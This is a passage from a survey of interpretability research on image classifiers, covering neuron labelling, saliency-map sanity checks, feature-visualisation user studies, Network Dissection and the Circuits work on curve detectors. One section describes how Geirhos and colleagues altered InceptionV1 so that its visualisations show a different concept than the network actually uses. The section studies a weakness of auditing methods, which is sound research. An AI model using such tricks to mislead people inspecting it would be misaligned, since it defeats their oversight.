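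Later systems need less human labelling. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to match neurons with concepts. MAIA gives a language model tools to generate and edit images, so it can remove a suspected cause and check whether the neuron's activation falls. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron that responds to several things as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat".

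Researchers have usually tested descriptions by asking people whether they fit the pictures that activate the neuron most. By this test, "animal" perfectly describes a neuron that responds only to dogs, because every dog picture shows an animal. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead measured how closely a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept rise and fall together across the whole collection of pictures. This is hard for rare concepts because people make mistakes, and their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 pictures in 1,000 contain lizards, such raters would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers showed raters the most informative pictures more often and combined several ratings of each, which cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000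 to $720. The Linear Explanations method gave the best results overall on the two vision networks they tested, ahead of newer systems that use large language models.

Some neurons may have no good description, and methods based on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly tend not to account for this. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes treating each description as a hypothesis, constructing new pictures that contain the described concept, and checking whether the neuron responds to them.

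### Heat maps of an untrained network

Saliency maps, often shown as heat maps, mark the pixels that mattered in one picture but not the feature that the network detected there. Some maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A map that explains the trained network should change as the network loses what it learned. Maps based on the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

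In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. Such maps look convincing because people recognise the outline of the object.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. When each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The original tests are still good evidence that a map can look sensible without explaining anything, but they do not prove that a method that fails on one task is useless on all others.

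### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Feature visualisations also look convincing, and for years researchers judged them mainly by eye. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether they help people predict a neuron's behaviour. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and, in most versions of the task, up to nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

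In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs as examples. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

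Synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs, the simpler method they were meant to improve on. The test images were also photographs, which might have given photographs an unfair advantage, but Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain how a network handles photographs. A more serious limit is that the test used only the extremes of each neuron's range, so someone could score 100% without knowing how the neuron responds in the middle. Researchers have since used this kind of task to compare whole networks, and a flaw in it came to light in 2026.

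Synthetic images might still be better at showing what causes a neuron to activate. Olah and colleagues had argued that they separate these causes from things that merely occur alongside them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with 323 people recruited online. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

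| What participants saw beforehand | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |

People did better than chance without any examples because the main object in a picture usually matters. Always choosing the copy that left more of this object visible was correct 63% of the time. The synthetic images improved people's predictions a little, but they had no advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the other participants, so carelessness probably does not explain the result. However, covering a large square is crude and may not separate an eye from the fur around it.

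*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a repeat of this task with 174 participants, several visualisation methods and three networks. Both the method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The weak 2021 result therefore does not show how well people could do with a better method.

### Networks altered to mislead

Someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that treats photographs and synthetic images differently. Let $F$ be the activation of the neuron for feathers and $D$ that of a neuron for doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for images made by feature visualisation, including the noise they start from. With a large constant $k$, the new neuron's activation $A$ can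 be written as

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big)$$

Suppose $k$ is 1,000, $F$ is 12 and $D$ is 3. On a photograph, the first term is zero and the second is 12, so the neuron responds to feathers as before. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and the first is 3, so the algorithm maximises $D$ and draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed every visualisation in the last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 neurons of one layer produce almost the same image with no loss of accuracy. This second method needed no added classifier, because synthetic images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does.

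An inspector who receives a network from a company therefore cannot rely on visualisations alone. Ordinary networks contain no such deliberate trick, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by the synthetic image for the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more alike only in the last third. A synthetic image of a cat can thus activate the "cat" neuron by a different route from a photograph of a cat. The experiment covered only neurons in the last layer, so the problem may be smaller for neurons nearer the input.

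Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably predict a neuron's activation on new images from its highest and lowest points alone. Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. Whether the activation is $x$ or $x^{50}$, it is lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at a brightness of 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second about 0.005. The proof rules out a guarantee for an unknown network, but it does not show that visualisations usually mislead. Researchers can also look at several varied images and at photographs from across the neuron's range of activation, which the proof does not cover. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to come up with ideas about a neuron, and other methods to confirm them.

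### Staying close to real photographs

Recent attempts to repair feature visualisation no longer seek the highest possible activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start with real pictures that activate the neuron and record the activations they cause in earlier layers. They then optimise a new image until its activations have a similar spread of high and low values. An image with twenty dogs' heads would cause too many high activations, so matching the spread discourages the repetition common in older visualisations. For neurons inside the network, they also give more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron under study. Otherwise, a visualisation of a neuron for birds' beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

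In the VITAL paper's experiments, which included a study with human participants, the method's images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. VITAL also worked on vision transformers. But for neurons inside the network, it starts from the pictures that activate them most, so it can miss anything those pictures don't show. It also makes the activations in some earlier layers resemble those of photographs, so a close match in those layers is no longer independent evidence that the image is faithful.

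Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to any fixed cut-off for the top pictures. Strong activations are rare, so many of the pictures above the cut-off only just pass it, and a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. They prefer to draw pictures with probability

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly activation counts. With $\beta = 1$, a picture with an activation of 3 is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as an equally natural picture with an activation of 1. No picture is excluded outright, so weaker responses can appear too. Zhou and colleagues generate the pictures with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images, and steer it towards higher activation.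 They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features spread over many neurons.

The diffusion model brings back an old difficulty with image generators, which is that part of a picture may come from the generator's habits rather than from what the feature responds to. If every picture for a feature shows a dog on grass, the feature may respond to grass, or the diffusion model may tend to put dogs on grass. Removing the grass and measuring the activation again would help distinguish these explanations.

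## Do the layers of a vision network go from simple shapes to complex ones?

People usually describe a trained image classifier as detecting edges in its early layers, textures and parts of objects in its middle layers, and whole objects in its last layers. Some of this is well supported, but some of it follows from how people build the networks, regardless of training. The idea began with experiments on cats, before these networks existed.

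### From cats to AlexNet

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the animals light and dark spots, but the cells did not respond. After several hours with one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and "the cell went off like a machine gun", according to *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the faint line cast by the slide's moving edge, not to the dot.

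Hubel and Wiesel then distinguished two types of cell. Most simple cells respond strongly to an edge in one place at one orientation. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, researchers can predict a simple cell's response to a new pattern by adding up the pattern's effects on the cell's light and dark regions, much as an edge filter does. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds over a range of positions. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* explains that Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its preferred orientation from several input cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. A complex cell would then combine signals from simple cells that share an orientation.

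Around 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network on this plan that alternated layers of simple and complex cells. Convolutional networks kept the arrangement. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues compare a filter repeated across the image to a set of simple cells, and max pooling to complex cells.

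AlexNet learned its first-layer filters during training, and many of the striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade out towards the sides. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, report that networks trained on natural images all tend to learn such filters and blobs of colour, whichever images they train on and even without labels. Researchers who find anything else in a first layer suspect a bug or badly chosen training settings. This first-layer pattern is the most consistently supported part of the usual claim that layers go from simple shapes to complex ones.

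### Tracing activations back to pixels

People can display first-layer filters directly as pictures. For the later layers, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvolutional network, which runs a classifier's operations in reverse. They trained a close relative of AlexNet for about 12 days on one graphics processor, then traced its activations as follows:

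1. Run the classifier on a picture and record which position had the largest value in each max-pooling block.
2. Choose one activation in a layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by returning each value to its recorded position and filling the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Replace any negative values with zero, as ReLU does.
5. Undo the filtering by multiplying each filter by the value at each position and adding the results together in the layer below.
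6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result is a grid of pixels.

Suppose the edge neuron with its bias of −10 outputs 0, 8, 0 and 3 in a 2×2 block. Pooling keeps the 8, which came from the top right. On the way back, the 8 returns to the top right and the 3 is lost. Multiplying the edge filter by 8 then gives three rows of −8, 0, 8, a picture of an edge with dark on the left and bright on the right. For a neuron several layers up, many such pieces add up to a patch of texture or a face.

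Zeiler and Fergus chose neurons at random from each layer after the first and displayed reconstructions of each neuron's nine strongest activations beside the patches of photographs that caused them. The first layer responded to edges and colours. Neurons in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and those in layer 3 to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with neurons for dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, neurons responded to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The top nine patches for one layer-5 neuron seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

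The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling a picture greatly changed the first layer's activations but had less effect on layers near the top.

The method also led to the improved classifier that Potts cites. AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Its second layer contained artefacts because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus switched to smaller filters that moved two pixels at a time.

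These reconstructions can look more informative than they are. Each one tends to resemble a piece of the original photograph because it uses the positions recorded from that photograph in step 1. Step 4 also discards negative values on the way back, as does guided backpropagation, which failed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues.

The occlusion tests are better evidence because they change the picture. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the class probabilities and the activity of the layer-5 neuron that had responded most strongly. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, this neuron responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the neuron's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell. If the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

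In the other two examples, the most active neuron was not the one that mattered most to the network's answer. In a picture of a car, it responded to lettering, but covering the wheel interfered more with the correct classification. In a picture with several objects, it responded to faces, while the answer depended on the dog. The reconstructions still located what activated the neurons.

Zeiler and Fergus also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared the changes in the network. In layer 5, the changes were more consistent across photographs when they covered an eye or the nose (scores of 0.067 to 0.079, where lower is more consistent) than when they covered random places (0.107). This suggests that the layer represents a dog's eye similarly from one dog to another, though five photographs is a small sample. By layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared.

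### Which layers can another network reuse?

Edge detectors should be useful for almost any photograph, unlike detectors for dogs' faces. Yosinski and colleagues measured how well learned features work for other classes by randomly dividing ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500 and training an AlexNet-style network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers to classify the other network's set.

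Copying one or two layers hardly changed accuracy. Copying three lowered it slightly, and copying four to seven lowered it more. Specialisation was only partly responsible. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze a network's lower layers and retrained its upper layers on the *same* classes. Accuracy still dropped, most of all when the frozen part ended at layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other during the original training in a way that retraining the upper layers did not restore. Specialisation accounted for most of the loss only when six or seven layers were copied.

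The loss in accuracy also depended on how different the tasks were. By the last copied layer, it reached 8% with the random division and 25% when one set contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Even so, copied layers worked better than random filters, which reduced accuracy almost to chance once they filled three layers.

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found a similar change from broad to narrow. Early layers could separate large groups of classes after a few passes through the training set, while later layers needed many more passes to separate individual classes. However, neither study measured how simple the features were, and a feature that helps with hundreds of classes, such as a fur detector, could still be complicated.

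### Detectors for objects that nobody labelled

A network trained to name objects might contain object detectors just because its labels are objects. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) therefore studied a copy of AlexNet trained on 2.4 million pictures of 205 types of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels did not mark where the beds or paintings were.

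For each neuron, online workers looked at 60 pictures with the most active regions highlighted. They named a common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six categories ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their pictures. Simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. After the last convolutional layer, the researchers found 15 neurons that responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different kinds of lamp. The scene network had more object detectors than the same architecture trained on ImageNet.

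Zhou and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that detecting objects helps the network recognise scenes. The number of neurons that detected each object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a type of scene. They also removed objects from pictures until removing any more would make the network misclassify the scene, and the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms. But 115 of the 256 neurons were not object detectors, so the network may also rely on textures or parts.

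### Counting the detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with an automatic score. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They then compared the region above the threshold, $M$, with the region labelled as a given concept, $L$:

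$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The top of the fraction counts the pixels that belong to both regions, and the bottom counts those that belong to at least one. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Here is a small example with two pictures, the second of which contains no dog:

```
picture 1: neuron   picture 1: dog   picture 2: neuron
     . X X .            . . X X            . . . .
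     . X X .            . . X X            X X . .
     . . . .            . . X X            . . . .
```

In the first picture, the regions share two pixels and together cover eight. The second picture adds two pixels to the total area but none to the overlap, because the neuron was active and there was no dog. The score for "dog" is therefore 2/10, or 0.2.

A neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, which is a low cutoff. If the two regions are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap the other. Some concepts need a low cutoff, though, because the threshold limits a neuron's active region to 0.5% of all the pixels in the collection. If sky fills 10% of those pixels, even a perfect sky detector can score only 0.05.

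People rated the automatic labels as well. Among neurons that people could describe, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where the list of concepts had few suitable words. Human descriptions are therefore a better guide to the early layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the human descriptions for AlexNet trained on places, which other people had checked:

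| What the neuron responds to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |

Colour detectors make up 63% of the described neurons in layer 1 and 6% in layer 5, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. This is good evidence for a trend from simple features to complex ones, but the table does not show a stage of parts between textures and objects. Object detectors are already the largest group in layer 3, and part detectors never make up more than 8% of the described neurons.

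A deeper network shows a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, after training it on scenes. The last convolutional layer had neurons matching 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The number of kinds of part peaked two layers earlier, at only 25, and that layer already had neurons matching 28 kinds of object. One neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes, although no training label named them. On ImageNet pictures, that neuron alone distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

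All these counts depend on the assumption that single neurons are sensible units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each neuron with a weighted sum of them all. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted to match would classify pictures exactly as before. Yet 80% fewer distinct concepts matched one of these sums than had matched a neuron. The concepts people can name therefore match single neurons far more often than they match random mixtures of neurons, even though some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

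### How much does the architecture guarantee?

Each first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11×11 pixels, so it could not detect a dog that fills half the picture. We know from the filter size, without an experiment, that detectors for objects this large appear only in later layers.

The calculated width of a neuron's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect it, grows in AlexNet from 19 pixels after the first pooling step to 195 after the last. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of this area the neurons depend on by covering small patches at about 5,000 positions in each picture and recording the change in activation. In the scene network, the measured width grew from about 18 pixels to only 72, or roughly a third of the picture's width. The largest pattern a neuron can detect therefore grows with depth, but more slowly than the calculated widths do.

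Receptive field size limits how complex a neuron's feature can be, but it does not explain why training produces so many object detectors. A layer-5 neuron can also respond to a colour, and 12 of those in the table do. Bau and colleagues compared networks with the same or nearly the same architecture but different training tasks. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to put the pieces of a picture back in order, had many texture detectors in the last convolutional layer but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to restore colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. Receptive fields grew in the same way in these networks, so the difference must come from training.

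Vision transformers could separate the two causes further, because even their first layer can draw on the whole picture.

### How good are the detectors?

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) find studies of this kind encouraging but "fairly impressionistic". Zeiler and Fergus chose their neurons at random, but they showed only each neuron's strongest responses and picked which examples to describe in words.

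Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, took a version of AlexNet that had received further training in locating objects and tested its neurons on every labelled part in a collection of pictures. The test covered 105 kinds of part, such as wheels, ears and wings, from 16 classes of object. The researchers made it easy by using pictures from the network's training set, cropping each one to the object, correcting the position and size of each neuron's active region, and searching for the best combination of neurons for each part.

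They scored each combination by its average precision, which is high when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms. The average score rose from 9.6 out of 100 in layer 1 to 24.2 in layer 5, so deeper layers did detect parts better. But how many parts the network had learned depended on the criterion:

| Criterion | Parts that passed, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average precision above 30 | 34 |
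| More than half of the examples found, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| People recognised the part in a neuron's ten strongest responses | 59 |

The gap between 34 and 71 means many combinations found a part but also responded to many other things. Large parts and parts that helped identify an object scored highest. A bicycle's wheel scored above 60, while a horse's ear scored below 7. The human judges looked only at the ten strongest responses, which also made the network look better than the stricter score did.

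Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then asked how many of the 256 neurons in layer 5 were part detectors. On average, for each class of object, people linked 7% of the neurons to a part of the object, 3% to backgrounds and about 10% to other things, such as colours or groups of parts. They found no consistent theme for most of the rest. One neuron responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

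These percentages are much lower than those in the scene network, partly because the test was harder. A neuron had to respond consistently within one class, so a neuron for dogs' heads would usually count as meaningless for cars. The results also depended on training. In the version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the average score for parts rose only from 17.5 to 18.1 over the last three convolutional layers.

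Gale and colleagues reject the term "object detector". Earlier researchers had used it for a neuron if more than 75% of the 60 pictures that activated it most strongly showed the same object. Since ImageNet has up to 1,300 training pictures per class, a neuron could meet this standard and still miss more than 1,200 pictures of its object. When Gale and colleagues tested AlexNet on whole classes, even its most selective neurons missed many examples, responded to many pictures of other things, or both. They found the same problems in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet neurons that other researchers had called object detectors.

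Their criticism is fair if "detector" means something that could replace a classifier. It weakens the claim about layers less, since a weak preference for dogs in layer 5 is still a more complex response than a strong preference for vertical stripes in layer 1. But giving each neuron a single name makes the neurons seem more selective than they are.

### Can anyone measure complexity?

Categories such as "texture" and "part" reflect what people find simple. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, instead measured how much of the network's computation a feature needs. They took ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the class scores. Each feature was a direction across many neurons. They then measured how well a simple weighted sum of each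 earlier layer's activations could predict the feature:

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell$$

Here $I_\ell$ is the information about the feature that such a sum can extract from layer $\ell$, and $n$ is the number of layers tested. With four layers, a feature with $I_\ell = 0.9$ at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. A feature with values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 has a complexity of 0.75, because such a sum can extract little information about it before the last layer.

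The simplest features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and, more surprisingly, watermarks. Features for people fell in the middle, although ImageNet has no class for people in general. The most complex features were for whiskers and insects' legs. Curves and ears were also near that end, even though people find curves simple and researchers have found curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1. The features a network computes easily therefore need not be the ones people find simple.

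Simple and complex features also took different routes through the network. ResNet50 has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. From about the third block onwards, the shortcuts carried nearly all the information about the simplest features. The most complex features were built up gradually, through both the shortcuts and the layers they bypass. The last layer therefore represents simple features, such as colours and lines, as well as complex ones, such as ears and whiskers.

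Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it became readable. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in the upper layers of their network. But individual neurons do not necessarily start simple and become complex. When Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet at different points in its training, they found no sign that neurons in the last convolutional layer detected textures before objects.

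Fel and colleagues also compared complexity with importance, which they defined as a feature's average contribution to the class scores. After one pass through the training set, the two had no clear relationship. After 90 passes, the simpler features contributed more. Among the most important 1% of features, complexity fell during training, possibly because training moved their computation to earlier layers.

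The measure defines a complex feature as one that is hard to read until late in the network, so it cannot prove that later layers contain more complex features. The definition does not imply the examples, the timing or the link with importance, so those are real findings. The measure also assumes that every layer makes features as easy to read as possible. Fel and colleagues concede that this is false early in training, which weakens the evidence for settling. They also studied only one network.

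### The version that survives

In convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs, evidence suggests that the most complex features in each layer become more complex with depth, and that object detectors make up a growing share of the neurons people can describe. However, later layers still contain simple features, and part detectors do not form a separate stage before object detectors. Most detectors in the later layers are also too unreliable to be named after the object they respond to.

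The stronger claim is that networks *build* complex features out of simple ones, so that a detector for dogs' heads works by combining detectors for eyes, noses and fur. These experiments cannot establish that, because they only show which features are present in each layer. Features in one layer affect those in the next through the weights, so finding out whether the head detector depends on the eye detector requires examining the weights.

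## Can the way a network builds a feature be read from its weights?

In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons in InceptionV1 from their weights. Beyond the first layer, interpreting a weight requires knowing what both of the neurons it connects respond to, so Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI worked that out before studying the weights. They published this work, which they called the Circuits project, as a series of articles starting in March 2020.

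### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the project with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each one corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer and often just a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these too.
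3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

They describe the claims as speculative and chose bold versions on purpose. They followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

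The second claim addresses a question the layer-by-layer studies did not answer. It can also be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

### A catalogue of 1,056 neurons

The researchers began with the first five layers of InceptionV1, which are close to the pixels and have relatively few neurons. They sorted all 1,056 neurons into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same pattern at different orientations. The last two of the five layers are called 3a and 3b.

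| Layer | Neurons | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | Edges, contrasts between colours |
| Second | 64 | Edges regardless of exact position or which side is dark |
| Third | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| 3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 3b | 480 | Larger curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, fur, eyes, crude small heads |

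Some of these features are easy to understand from their weights. The 3×3 edge neuron described earlier responds only when the bright side is on the right, and a neuron with the opposite weights responds only when it is on the left. A second-layer neuron with positive weights from both responds to either edge. In layer 3a, the weights from colour detectors to a neuron for black-and-white regions are almost all negative, so the neuron is active only where those detectors are inactive.

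The researchers invented the families for convenience and suspect that only some of them reflect real divisions in the network. They studied a few neurons for months and others for a few minutes. Layer 3b in particular has many neurons with no simple description, including some that seem to be on the way to detecting parts of animals but still respond to many other things.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

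The project's most detailed study concerns ten neurons in layer 3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts that networks have, and ear or face detectors, which many researchers doubt are real.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for varied images. The photographs that activated the neurons most also contained curves at the expected orientation. But many of the top photographs for neuron 379 showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether it was a clock detector. They calculated how much each neuron in layer 3a had contributed to its sum before ReLU, and found that the contributions came from the curves in the pictures.

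One researcher then sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing neuron 379's activations. The strongest activations matched his "curve" label well. But most activations were weak, and many of the pictures that produced them seemed to contain no curve. When the team weighted each activation by its size and by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy pictures, because they found faint curves in many pictures labelled as having none when they analysed contributions. That is plausible, but it relies on their interpretation of the neurons in layer 3a being correct.

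Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence because the researchers could control every property. Each neuron responded most strongly, up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, to curves close to the one in its feature visualisation. Colour and brightness made little difference. An angle made of two straight lines produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The neurons also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which fits with curve detection because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

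In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's response weakened and the neighbouring detector's grew. Together the ten neurons cover most orientations, and neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once help fill the gaps. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to search for more curve features.

The detectors also have flaws. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter their response by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond more strongly when small lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like spokes on a wheel. The researchers have several explanations but don't clearly favour one.

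### How the weights assemble a curve

A curve consists of short pieces that are almost straight, each at a slightly different angle. A network can therefore detect a curve by looking for the right edge at each point along it. Here is a small detector for an arch. It takes input from three edge detectors, for rising, flat and falling edges, at six positions:

```
rising edge /     flat edge —      falling edge \
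  0   0   0        0   1   0         0   0   0
  1   0  -1       -1   0  -1        -1   0   1
```

The positive weights follow the shape of the arch, with a rising edge at the lower left, a flat one at the top and a falling one at the lower right. Edges at the wrong angle have negative weights. Suppose each edge detector outputs 1 where its edge is present and 0 elsewhere, and the arch detector has a bias of −1.

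| Edges in the picture | Weighted sum | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Arch without its right side | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Arch with the two slanted edges swapped | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Flat line along the top | 1 | 0 |
| Flat line along the bottom | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

The swapped version contains the same three edges as the arch, but the detector does not respond to it because two of them are in the wrong place. Rotating all three grids half a turn gives a detector for cups.

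InceptionV1's weights follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The curve detectors in 3b take most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in 3a. Olah and colleagues displayed the weights between an early curve detector and a later one as a 5×5 grid. When the two neurons detect curves of similar orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. When they detect curves of opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. These negative weights should suppress responses to curves facing the wrong way, and the detectors in 3b don't respond to such curves, while those in 3a respond weakly.

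The grids also rotate with the orientation of the detector, as the grids for arches and cups do. This symmetry makes the circuit much easier to explain, because someone who understands one detector largely understands the others. The complete circuit, from pixels to 3b, has around 50,000 weights and biases, and by one estimate the symmetry reduces the amount people have to understand by a factor of about 50.

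This account is simplified. Between 3a and 3b, InceptionV1 first compresses the activations into fewer channels. The researchers multiplied the weights of this step by those of the next, which leaves out a ReLU between them. They also set aside many smaller weights whose role they do not know.

### Writing the weights by hand

If the explanation is right, someone should be able to use it to build a curve detector without copying the trained weights. The researchers did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network. The program started with edge filters, combined them into lines and small curves, and combined those into larger curves. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

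*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves. The hand-written neurons' activations approximated those of the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written neurons handled colour and texture less well.

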